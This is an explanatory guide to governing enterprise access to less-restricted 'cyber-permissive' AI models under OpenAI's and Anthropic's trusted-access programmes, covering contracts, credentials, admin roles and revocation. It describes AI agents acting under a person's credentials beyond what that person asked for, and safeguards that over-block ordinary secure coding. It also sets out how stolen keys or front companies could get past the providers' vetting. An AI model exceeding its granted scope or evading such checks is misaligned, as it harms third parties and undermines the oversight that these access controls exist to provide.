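# Governing enterprise access to cyber-permissive AI models: ownership, credentials, prohibited uses and revocation

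## What trusted access to a cyber-permissive model is

A cyber-permissive model is an AI model, or a setting of one, that refuses fewer security requests from approved users than from the public. Under trusted access, the provider checks who a person or organisation is and what security work they do, then lifts some of its blocks for them. The two main programmes are Daybreak, run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), run by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The provider decides who may enter a programme, and an approved organisation then controls who uses its access.

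### Why providers block security work, and whom that hinders

Security work is dual-use, meaning that the same skills serve defence and attack. A proof of concept, for example, is a short program that shows a software flaw can be exploited. Defenders run it to check that a patch works, and intruders can use the same code to break in. Both may type the same request, so a provider that sees only the request cannot tell them apart. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives dual use as the reason the company's public models block most cyber work, and acknowledges that the blocks still catch some ordinary secure coding by mistake.

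Providers had reason to worry about misuse. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents (models that carry out chains of actions on their own) to infiltrate roughly 30 targets, with the AI doing most of the tactical work (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes more cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. The company considers AI-written exploits a smaller part of the danger than the speed and reach attackers gain at every stage of an intrusion, which may help explain why the blocks cover much more than exploit code.

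Safeguard classifiers, which are automated checks outside the model, screen requests and block the ones that look risky. Separately, training leads the model itself to decline certain tasks. A provider can switch off a classifier for one customer without changing the model, but changing what the model declines generally takes a differently trained model.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models by the summer. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a sharper complaint from TechCrunch that attackers can strip the guardrails from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, so blocks on a hosted model may restrict only people who obey the rules. Some researchers say this even of OpenAI's lower tier for approved defenders.

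CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners given access through an early Anthropic programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. It also reports that more than 33,000 of the flaws found in the wider effort, which includes Anthropic's own open-source scanning, have so far been rated critical or high. The numbers come from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners. They measure what strong models can find, but nobody has a matching figure for flaws missed because a classifier stopped the search. Ordinary Anthropic customers can still review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts without special access.

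### What changes for an approved user

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 7 May 2026) compares GPT-5.5's responses to the same request under its public setting and for a verified user. The request was for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published flaw in React Server Components, part of a common website-building toolkit. Under the public setting, the user received either a warning instead of an answer or harmless substitutes such as a version scanner and detection rules. For the verified user, the model wrote a deliberately vulnerable test server and an exploit to run against it.

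The next request was for the exploit to run a command on a live machine at a given address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and suggested checks on systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant trained to be more permissive, built the attack workflow and tested it on the local copy. An address does not show whether the user is allowed to attack the machine, so the provider is relying on its earlier vetting and the user's word.

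OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, published on 10 August 2026, reports how often the company's models completed requests about chaining exploits, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges on a system. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model under Daybreak Blue, the tier for most defenders, completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only through the upper tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

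Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a comparable exercise, in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. Without CVP access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the lowest tier, they intervened at some point in 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they never intervened, and the model completed 34 attempts.

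Both companies chose offensive tasks for these tests, so the figures do not show how often blocks will interrupt an analyst who studies malware. They do show that the big step is between the defensive tier and the red-team tier (a red team attacks its own organisation, with permission, to find weak points). A stolen red-team login would be far more useful to an intruder than a stolen defensive one. The defensive login would still be of some use, since the exploit for the React flaw came from the lower level of access.

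Permissive access has always come with restrictions. In May, OpenAI was still blocking credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third-party systems for its vetted users, and Anthropic keeps real-time blocks on ransomware in its red-team tier. But approved users now get a more capable model as well as one that refuses less. In May, OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as little more capable than its ordinary model, only more willing to answer. On 5 November, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company claimed that its newest cyber model outperforms its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks, even those that Astra does not refuse.

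### From two pilots to tiered programmes

OpenAI moved first. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, with automated identity checks, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model OpenAI had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading dangerous abilities.

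Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The project gave Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other named partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. About 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Nolan reported that the company had no plans to release the preview generally. Around the same time, Anthropic began the original CVP, a separate, more modest scheme that reduced the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

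On 14 April, a week after Glasswing, OpenAI said it would widen its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers for people willing to verify more about themselves, and a permissive model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. In May it announced Daybreak, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* describes as building on Trusted Access for Cyber and extending it into software development. On its help page, OpenAI now calls Daybreak Access its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The two current tiers, Blue and Red, date from 10 August. On 3 September, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

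Glasswing added 150 organisations on 2 June, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into an expanded CVP with three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized Access tier, which covers testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

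### Broad access or narrow access

In the spring the two companies disagreed about how many people should have access. OpenAI wanted to make the tools as widely available as the risk of misuse allowed, with standard identity checks for basic access and stricter ones for more permissive models. It argues that attackers will use AI at scale whatever any one provider does, so every defender without access is a loss.

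Anthropic started from much the same premise, that such capabilities would soon spread, but reached the opposite policy. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it explained that a small group securing the most important software should have a head start before comparable models became widely available or reached malicious actors. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

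So the dispute was about how well checks and classifiers could keep attackers out of a large programme, and how much waiting would harm defenders left out of a small one, not about one model being much more dangerous. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level hacking exercises and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Mythos finished three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished two. Commercial interest also played a part. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the trade press that AI providers need customers to buy subscriptions and consume tokens.

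OpenAI and Anthropic have moved much closer together on access. OpenAI began to limit its most permissive model, Cyber, almost at once, after criticising Anthropic's limits on Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline of 30 April listed by the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). A week later it released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic has loosened its limits. Under the 6 October rules in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), independent researchers and bug bounty hunters (people who report flaws for a reward) can apply for Defense Access and are promised a decision in about two days. Every tier includes a Mythos model.

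OpenAI and Anthropic now differ mainly on who can use their top tiers. OpenAI's August announcement opens both Blue and Red to approved individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic admits only organisations to its two upper tiers, caps the number of users, and, together with the US government, reviews each applicant for Specialized Access. A company may well be subject to both regimes, since Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were in both programmes by May.

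### Who enrolled, and who is using the access now

In April 2026, while both programmes were growing, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that issues cloud security guidance, published a research note on what trusted access requires of customers. The PDF labels the note unofficial, AI-assisted research, so it carries less weight than the Alliance's formal guidance.

An identity check shows who enrolled, but not who is using the credential now. The provider examines a passport or a business registration once, and afterwards receives only requests from an approved account or with an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who holds the key gets the same treatment as the enrolled person. The original approval stays in place when people leave, keys end up in shared files or a contractor borrows a login. OpenAI made a similar point in May, when it wrote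 that wider access would need more confidence about who is using the model, what they are targeting and whether they have authority for the work. A check at enrolment addresses only the first of these, and only for the day on which it takes place.

The Alliance's note describes three ways in which this goes wrong:

- A thief obtains a verified user's credentials and works under that user's approval.
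- An AI agent acts under a person's credentials, and does things which that person never asked for or saw.
- An attacker sets up a front company that looks like a genuine security business and passes the check.

Outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor in the same month, so the concern was not a remote one.

This argument gives the customer four duties. The first is to name an owner, a person or team that answers for the agreement with the provider and may cut off access. The account administrator is not always the right choice, because someone who can assign licences may not know whether anyone authorised a given penetration test. OpenAI's participant terms address responsibility by contract, and Anthropic asks for a named company officer to sign off before a customer uses its access to serve clients.

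The customer should also treat the credentials as privileged secrets, and store, limit, replace and monitor them more strictly than ordinary passwords. On its October page, Anthropic tells organisations with more than one tier to treat each grant like any other privileged access, and it is moving its programme towards short-lived credentials. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Such measures make theft harder or limit how long a stolen credential works, but they cannot establish that the person using it is the one who signed up.

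Users have to know what the programme forbids. A public model shows them roughly where the limits are by blocking requests that cross them. A permissive model will often do the work anyway, so users need to know the rules before they make a request, or the organisation has to build the rules into the limits it sets on an agent. In August, OpenAI advised specifying which systems an agent may access and which actions it may take, and enforcing this through the agent's permissions.

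Finally, somebody must be able to revoke access quickly, whether for one user, one key or the whole organisation. The provider keeps its own power to do this. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The customer needs a separate power to revoke access because it will usually know first that an employee has resigned or a laptop has gone missing. Only the provider's power helps against a front company, since such a company could name an owner, replace its keys on schedule and brief its staff on every rule.

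## OpenAI's participant terms: who answers for the access

An organisation that joins Daybreak accepts a short contract, the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, which keeps the programme's old name. OpenAI attaches it to the application form. On 8 August 2026, two days before the Blue and Red tiers began, OpenAI's Telugu edition of that form contained the full terms in English. The current English form, *Request Daybreak Access*, uses the new name, so a company applying now should compare the terms in that form with the August wording before signing.

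The addendum adds six clauses to a contract the company already has. For most customers that contract is OpenAI's standard Services Agreement, but some large customers have negotiated an Enterprise Agreement, and companies that use the models through Amazon Bedrock have a separate agreement. In every case the company makes the promises. No clause requires it to name a programme owner, but somebody has to carry out each promise, sometimes at short notice, and a legal department cannot see most of what the promises cover.

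### What the company promises when it applies

The form asks about the organisation, the person submitting the application, the company's existing relationship with OpenAI and the security work it plans. The company guarantees that the answers are true and correct in every respect. The signer gives a weaker assurance that, after proper inquiry, the answers are accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. The signer also confirms that they have authority to sign and have obtained every internal approval the company needs. If an honest lawyer passes on a wrong description of the security team's work, the company has still broken its guarantee.

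So before anyone signs, someone has to find out the true answers. For instance, they may need to ask the head of the red team whether it tests only the company's own systems. OpenAI also expects applicants to answer further questions after it grants access.

The duty to keep the answers current is easier to miss. The addendum first requires notice of "material changes", but it then makes any failure to report a changed answer in writing a material breach, so it is safest to report every change. The breach counts against the main agreement as well as the addendum. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard Services Agreement, either side may terminate if the other does not repair a material breach within 30 days of written notice, and any unpaid minimum spending commitment then falls due immediately. An outdated answer about a security team could therefore put a company's ordinary ChatGPT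 service at risk, although correcting the form within the 30 days should prevent that.

Ordinary events can make an answer out of date. The form names the person who submitted it, so that person's resignation may be a change to report. An acquisition may alter the description of the organisation, and a new consulting business may alter the description of the work. Staff in human resources, corporate development or sales hear of such changes first, but they have probably never seen the form. Someone has to keep a copy of the submitted answers and review it with them regularly.

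### What the company owes while the access is live

The company may give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need for it. The addendum defines neither "personnel" nor "valid need", so the company has to decide what counts as a need, and it should be able to explain its decision for each person it gives access. The lack of a definition for "personnel" matters more to firms that rely on contractors or subsidiaries. The standard agreement lets affiliated companies use a customer's account and makes the customer liable for them, but the addendum forbids sharing the approved credentials with third parties. A firm whose testers work for an outside agency would do well to get OpenAI's view in writing before it adds them.

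Organisations approved for the government version face narrower limits. They may use it only for the approved government mission or for infrastructure that a government has validated, not for general corporate security. A defence contractor with this access could not use it to protect its own office network, so someone there has to keep the two kinds of work separate.

Under the addendum, approved access credentials are the organisation ID, API keys and individual user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The customer is responsible for everything done through them, with no exception for theft, a careless employee or an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also make customers responsible for supervising OpenAI's agentic features and for what those features do. In practice, the customer needs a list that links every credential, including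 keys used only by programs, to a named person, so that it knows whose activity it is answering for.

A standard customer must tell OpenAI "promptly" when it becomes aware of unauthorised access, but a trusted-access customer must do so "immediately", even if it only has a reasonable suspicion. The trusted-access customer must also report any use for a purpose OpenAI has not approved, such as an employee pointing the model at a stranger's server out of curiosity. Many legal departments prefer to confirm an incident before they tell anyone outside the company, but waiting could break this contract. The person who watches the alerts therefore needs permission to write to OpenAI while the facts are still unclear.

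### Who pays, and when OpenAI may stop the service

The addendum contains an indemnity, which requires the customer to defend OpenAI and cover what it has to pay third parties, including reasonable lawyers' fees, if these result from a use of the approved credentials that breaks the terms. The clause applies to "any use", which on a plain reading includes use by a thief. If an intruder used a company's key to break into a hospital and the hospital sued OpenAI, the company would probably have to pay. Government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to an indemnity are exempt.

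The addendum also removes all the customer's usual limits on liability for its obligations under the addendum, including those it owes directly to OpenAI. The May 2025 agreement caps what either side can owe at the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but excludes indemnities from that cap. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, quotes the same exception from the version dated 1 January 2026. The hospital's claim would therefore have been uncapped even without the addendum.

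Suppose a company pays OpenAI $400,000 a year and fails to report that its security team has started working for clients. Under the standard agreement, OpenAI could recover at most $400,000 for its own losses from that failure, unless the company was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. The addendum removes the customer's cap and its usual protection against claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but leaves OpenAI's own limits in place. The addendum's definition of the Services Agreement also appears to include a signed Enterprise Agreement, so a company that negotiated a lower cap may lose that too. Its lawyers need to settle this before it signs, and whoever buys its insurance should know about it.

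Under the participant terms, OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary, at its sole discretion, to protect its services or its business. It may suspend or end trusted access without a refund, ask for more documents, or impose new conditions. The ordinary agreement is less strict. It gives three grounds for suspending a customer (a legal requirement, a breach, or a security emergency) and commits OpenAI to reasonable efforts to give notice, keep the suspension narrow and restore service promptly. The 2026 agreement, as quoted by ConductAtlas, makes fees non-refundable unless the law or the contract provides otherwise, so the lack of a refund is less of a change than it seems. The interruption matters more, and the company should decide in advance how it would investigate an intrusion if it suddenly lost its permissive model.

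### Who holds which switch

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, as it stood at the end of November, every Daybreak control is off by default, so users see no change after approval until the customer's own administrators turn the controls on. The process involves several people, who may work in different departments.

Any user can start an application for a company, but an enterprise administrator must approve and submit it, according to OpenAI's Daybreak overview of 30 November. One approval covers access to the models through both the API, which the company's own programs use, and the ChatGPT workspace, which people use directly and to sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An administrator who deals only with the API can therefore obtain approval that also covers colleagues who use the ChatGPT workspace.

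The next step is a Know Your Business check, which establishes that the applicant is a real company. Persona, an identity-verification firm, emails the contact named in the application. If that person has left or mistakes the message for spam, the application stalls. Once OpenAI has finished its own checks and set up the access, it sends a welcome email to the organisation or workspace administrator, who may be yet another person.

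On the API side, only an owner of the whole organisation can turn on Daybreak, and must do so separately for each project (a division of the account with its own keys). The default project, which exists from the start, does not qualify. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page of 21 November, being a project's owner does not allow someone to change its Daybreak settings. An engineer who runs the project day to day, and who may be the first to notice something odd, therefore cannot use those settings to turn off its permissive access.

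In ChatGPT, a workspace owner controls access to Daybreak. The onboarding guide advises owners to leave it off in the workspace's default settings and turn it on only for a chosen role, so that new employees do not receive it automatically. Admins, who rank below owners, can invite and remove members and manage some settings, according to OpenAI's *Inviting and managing your team* (2025). An admin can remove a suspicious user from the workspace but may be unable to change the Daybreak setting. The company may also have a global administrator, who manages sign-in for all its OpenAI accounts. OpenAI's help pages state that this role does not automatically include owner rights in every workspace or API organisation.

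Someone who signs in to Codex with an API key gets whatever access the key's project has, regardless of their workspace role. If the workspace owner removes an employee's Daybreak role, the employee can therefore still use the permissive model with a key from a project that has access to it. The programme owner may never need to change workspace roles or project access, but must know who controls each.

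In June, OpenAI told customers to enable trusted access only on an organisation reserved for internal security work, not on one that also served customer-facing traffic. By November, a company could instead confine Daybreak to an internal-only project within a larger organisation, where those project controls were available. This saves running a second account, but people who became API organisation owners for unrelated reasons, such as running a product's billing, may now be able to enable Daybreak on other projects. OpenAI's quickstart for new ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces asks customers to settle who the owners and admins are before they invite staff widely. A company joining Daybreak has reason to review its API owners too.

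In Codex, someone who signs in through ChatGPT must turn on a Daybreak toggle before making a request, and a program that calls the API must select the tier for the request. Otherwise the usual safeguards apply, so an approved analyst can do routine work without the extra permissions.

Before the first piece of work, the company should also name the person who will run it and the person who will review it. OpenAI recommends starting with a single code repository, branch or alert. The suggested test of access is to request an exploit of the React Server Components flaw, to be run only on a local machine. Review is therefore needed from the first day, since this test may produce working attack code. A refusal does not prove that access is missing, because the request may have used the wrong model or an old key, or hit a limit that still applies to approved users.

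### What Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber add

Approval for Blue does not include Red. By 30 November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although some had access as an exception. A company with Red must enable and enforce single sign-on in every organisation or workspace where it uses the tier. Single sign-on means that staff log in through their employer's identity system, so closing a leaver's company account also ends their sign-in to OpenAI. Programs that use an API key do not go through that login, and closing the account does not by itself disable the key. The hardware-key rule for individual Daybreak accounts is separate from the organisation's onboarding, so the security of a single sign-on login depends largely on how the company has set up its identity system.

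Red approval for the organisation as a whole can also reduce refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models, according to OpenAI's November overview page. The onboarding guide gives the simpler rule that Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue. Because the two pages differ, the programme owner should test what Blue users get after a Red approval and review who is on the Blue list.

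Every Red organisation is eligible for the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval for the model, and by default OpenAI accepts API requests for it only from internet addresses on an approved list (IP allowlisting). Unlike single sign-on, this stops a thief from using a stolen key unless they can also send requests from the company's network. Somebody has to maintain the list, because if the company changes its internet provider, OpenAI will reject its requests until someone updates the addresses. An administrator in a hurry may approve a far wider range than the company uses.

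Companies that do not want OpenAI to keep their prompts can request zero data retention, but Daybreak approval does not include it. The company must arrange it for the particular API organisation and service it will use. Projects with zero data retention generally also need an arrangement OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Privacy staff therefore need to decide whether to request zero data retention before anyone submits confidential files.

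### A 2,000-person company assigns the duties

Suppose a payments-software company with 2,000 employees has approval for Red and GPT-6 Cyber. Twelve engineers use the models through the workspace, and an automated code scanner uses an API key. The general counsel signed the application. The company makes its head of product security the programme owner and gives each duty to one role.

| Duty | Role that answers for it | If only the general counsel is named |
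|---|---|---|
| Check the application answers | Head of product security (programme owner) | The signer vouches for security work they have not examined |
| Answer the business check and later questions | Programme operations coordinator | Messages may go to a contact who has left |
| Report changed answers in writing | Compliance manager | Nobody compares company news with the form |
| Decide who needs access | Security operations manager (deputy owner) | The list grows and nobody removes names |
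| Control API projects | Platform engineering lead | The signer cannot open the settings |
| Control workspace roles | IT workspace manager | Leavers from the team keep the permissive role |
| Maintain single sign-on and the address list | Identity and network manager | A change of network breaks access or widens it |
| Report suspected misuse | Incident lead on duty | The report waits for office hours |
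| Handle indemnity and insurance | General counsel | This one has an owner |
| Plan for a suspension | Incident response manager | Investigators lose a tool and have no substitute |
| Run and review the first workflow | Application security engineer; senior engineer | Nobody checks the exploit or the proposed fix |

The general counsel's signature settles authority and liability but little else. Suppose that in the third month the company buys a 150-person firm that tests clients' security. Its testers join the workspace, and the IT manager gives them the same role as the existing engineers. The general counsel handled the purchase but does not know which role includes Daybreak access. The IT manager knows about the role but has never read the application form, which describes only internal work. Although no one has acted dishonestly, the form is now out of date, and if the new testers use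 Daybreak on client work, they also break OpenAI's internal-only rule.

With the duties assigned in the table, the compliance manager sees the acquisition in the monthly review and compares it with the form. The deputy keeps the new testers off the access list, and the company writes to OpenAI before they start. This takes perhaps an hour. The compliance manager could still miss the acquisition, but checking for it is now part of their job.

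A shared security mailbox would be a poor substitute for named people, because everyone on it can reasonably assume that a colleague has dealt with a warning. It is still useful as the contact address on the application, provided that the coordinator is responsible for reading it.

### Whether a single owner becomes a bottleneck

Security managers may object that relying on one accountable owner will cause delays. If every new user and every suspicious event has to wait for the head of product security, an engineer may lose a night's work during an intrusion, and a stolen key may stay active while the owner is on a flight. These delays are more serious because the duty to notify OpenAI immediately applies even on holidays. If the owner personally holds every administrator role, that account also becomes the best target in the company for attackers.

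Much of this follows from assuming that the owner performs every task. The owner answers for the result, but the table above gives most of the work to other people. A named deputy can act with full authority when the owner is away. In an emergency, the company can let the incident lead on duty cut off access and notify OpenAI without asking permission, while only the owner or deputy may restore it. The rules differ because a missed cut-off can do more harm than a needless one. A needless cut-off may delay a patch or an investigation for some hours, and an owner can turn the control back on without a new application to OpenAI. A missed cut-off may let a thief run attacks for which the company has to pay.

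An incident lead who is authorised to cut off access also needs the software permissions to do it. A lead who is only a project owner cannot change the project's Daybreak setting. The company could make each incident lead an API organisation owner, but this would add several powerful accounts, which limiting access was meant to avoid. It could instead keep two API organisation owners on call and give the incident lead their phone numbers. In a large company the second arrangement is probably better, provided the on-call owners answer at night. In the workspace, the incident lead can be an admin, who can remove a user without having an owner's full powers.

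The objection is partly right, because approvals do take longer when one person must agree to them, and an incident may need an extra analyst overnight. The owner can approve a reserve list in advance, so that the workspace owner on call only has to add the analyst to the right role. In a small firm, the owner, the workspace owner and the incident lead may all be the same person, and a deputy is then the only real protection against absence. The deputy needs a separate account with the same powers, because OpenAI's standard agreement forbids customers from sharing one person's login among several users.

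## Anthropic's tiers: seats, workspaces and short-lived credentials

Under OpenAI's terms, a customer decides how to protect most of its access and is liable if the protection fails, whereas Anthropic prescribes more of the protection. An organisation that applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program must formally state that it has each of the security controls on a list. Anthropic also builds some of its rules into the Claude Console, the website where companies manage their use of its API, so that permissive access stays off until the customer's settings comply. Unless another date is given, the rules below come from Anthropic's help page as of 2 December 2026.

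### What each tier asks of an applicant

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals on any paid plan | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account |
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems, research on the most severe techniques |
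| Approved users | No default limit (an individual's access covers only that person) | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of the team's or firm's offensive work | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access does not allow |
| Controls to attest to | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days (stricter from 15 December 2026) | Phishing-resistant authentication; keys replaced every seven days; company-domain accounts; organisation-controlled devices; outbound network controls; background checks | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
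| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Multi-factor authentication means that signing in takes more than a password. It is phishing-resistant if a fake login page cannot capture the credentials, as with a hardware key or a passkey. Outbound network controls limit where a machine can send traffic, which matters on machines that build and run exploits.

For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work in their own words.

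Red Team Access requires more paperwork. A company's own red team has to name its leader, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It must show that the company runs a security programme, with either a current certificate under the ISO 27001 security standard or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also provide evidence that its members can do the work, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted report of an internal test.

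A firm that tests other people's systems can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name. Anthropic accepts, for instance, a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws. One credited flaw is much less evidence than a bank's in-house team has to provide, although Anthropic warns that having the right documents does not guarantee approval. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client paperwork. A company that relies on outside testers cannot enrol them as its own, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply. OpenAI's addendum leaves open whether a company can enrol outside testers.

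Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. Anthropic expects most power or water companies to do their defensive work under Defense Access. An applicant for the top tier has to explain what it cannot do under Red Team Access. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier receives that tier while the review continues.

### Confining a grant to the people who need it

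Anthropic uses the term "grant" for an approval it has issued to a customer. On most products, a grant has no effect until an administrator attaches it to a group of users. In the Console that group is a workspace, Anthropic's counterpart to an OpenAI project. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an organisation administrator creates a workspace, adds only the approved users, and switches on the grant for it. The grant stays inactive until the workspace meets every requirement of the tier, and the Console shows the administrator which requirement is missing.

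As with OpenAI's projects, the default workspace does not qualify. Anthropic gives no reason, but every service account (an identity for a program) automatically belongs to the default workspace, so a grant there would cover all of a company's automated tools, including those that serve customers.

In Claude Enterprise, the version of the chat product for large companies, an owner attaches the grant to a custom role and chooses which groups of staff hold that role. Built-in roles do not carry the grant, so users who still have a built-in role remain blocked after approval. This is likely to cause complaints in the first week.

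Team plans have no such division, and the grant covers every user. If a 40-person software company on a Team plan enrols so that its three security engineers can analyse malware, the blocks are also reduced for the other 37 people. The company also needs separate approval to serve customers from that account, because it cannot keep customer work apart from the permissive access. It could move the three engineers to a Console account, or to a separate organisation that makes its own application. Covering every user makes little difference to a very small security firm where everyone does the security work.

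Each organisation applies separately, and Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its Console account as two organisations. OpenAI's single approval covers both the engineers and the code scanner of the payments company described earlier. With Anthropic, the company would probably need two applications and would then have two sets of members to review. A company that applies with the wrong account has to apply again.

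Customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider have to separate security work at the account level. According to Anthropic's October instructions for its platforms on Amazon and Google and for Microsoft Foundry, approved access applied to every workspace in the linked account. A company that keeps its products and security tools in one cloud account would do better to link a separate account for security work. Anthropic now advises customers to keep each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account, and to give red-team access only to people who do offensive work and Defense Access to the rest of the security staff.

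### How one administrator can cut off every tester

In Red Team Access, every administrator of the Console organisation takes up one of the 75 seats, even if that person never uses the model. A bank with 70 testers and 6 administrators who are not also testers would therefore fill 76 seats, one over the limit. Every workspace would then lose its CVP access until the count fell to 75 or below.

With six administrators, the bank has room for 69 testers. Under Specialized Access, which has 25 places, it would have room for 19. An administrator who also tests systems presumably counts once.

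A bank is more likely to exceed the limit by appointing an administrator than by adding a tester, because whoever adds testers will probably be watching the count. For example, a bank with exactly 69 testers might exceed it when someone in finance needs to see an invoice and a colleague makes them an administrator. The red team could then lose access to the model halfway through an exercise without knowing why. This is more likely during an incident, when companies tend to hand out powerful roles. The arrangement suggested earlier for OpenAI, with two organisation owners on call at night, would use two seats here.

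The Console shows how many seats are in use, so the people who appoint administrators should check it first. It makes sense to keep a few seats empty as a margin and to check the count again after adding the first service account to the workspace. In both upper tiers, a company may add only members of the team it named in its application, and each of them must meet the tier's security requirements.

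### Weekly keys, and the change on 15 December

Multi-factor authentication does nothing to protect a copied API key. The seven-day rule limits how long the copy works.

After a key is replaced, the old one keeps working until someone deletes it or it expires. The Console therefore currently requires keys in a workspace with Defense Access to expire within seven days. Anthropic's *Authentication* explains that a key's expiry date is fixed when a user creates the key, and that nobody can reactivate an expired key. Anthropic emails the creator of a seven-day key one day before it expires but sends no warning for keys with shorter lives. If the creator is on holiday, an automated scanner that uses the key can stop unexpectedly.

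A personal key acts as its owner and stops working when the owner leaves the organisation. A workspace key, an older type, belongs to no one and keeps working after its creator leaves, until it expires or someone disables it. Under a weekly expiry rule, a former employee could still use a workspace key for up to seven days.

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer accepts API keys, including the three-hour key that the Console offers. Anthropic describes the ban in one place as covering "static or long-lived" keys, but the setup instructions on the same page rule out all API keys. Organisations that joined before October keep their existing terms for the models they already use, so some companies may work under two sets of rules for a time.

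### How a program proves its identity without a key

Anthropic recommends workload identity federation as the replacement. A workload is a program that runs without a person operating it, and federation means that Anthropic relies on an identity system the customer already operates. Most large companies have one in their cloud platform.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes three things that an administrator sets up beforehand. The service account is a named identity for the program, with no email address, password or Console login. The issuer entry identifies the company's identity system, so that Anthropic knows whose signatures to trust. A federation rule connects the two by stating which tokens from that issuer may act as which service account. Each time the program needs access, the exchange runs as follows:

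1. The company's identity system gives the program a signed token, a short piece of data that names the system and the program. The signature shows that nobody else produced or altered it.
2. The program sends the token to Anthropic and specifies which federation rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the issuer's public keys, then checks the token against every condition in the rule. It does not look for another rule that might fit.
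4. Anthropic confirms that the service account belongs to the workspace in question, and returns a short-lived access token for that account.
5. The program sends the access token with its requests. Before it expires, Anthropic's client software repeats the exchange and obtains a new one.

Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) says that the company's audit logs record every exchange and every request against the service account. The logs therefore show which program made a request, as long as each program has its own service account.

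The scheme depends on how carefully the administrator writes the rule. A good rule for the payments company's scanner names the exact job that runs it. The administrator can instead write a pattern that matches any job name with the same beginning, which saves work when the company adds more jobs. But if the pattern covers every job in the production system, any of those jobs can act as the scanner and use its permissive model.

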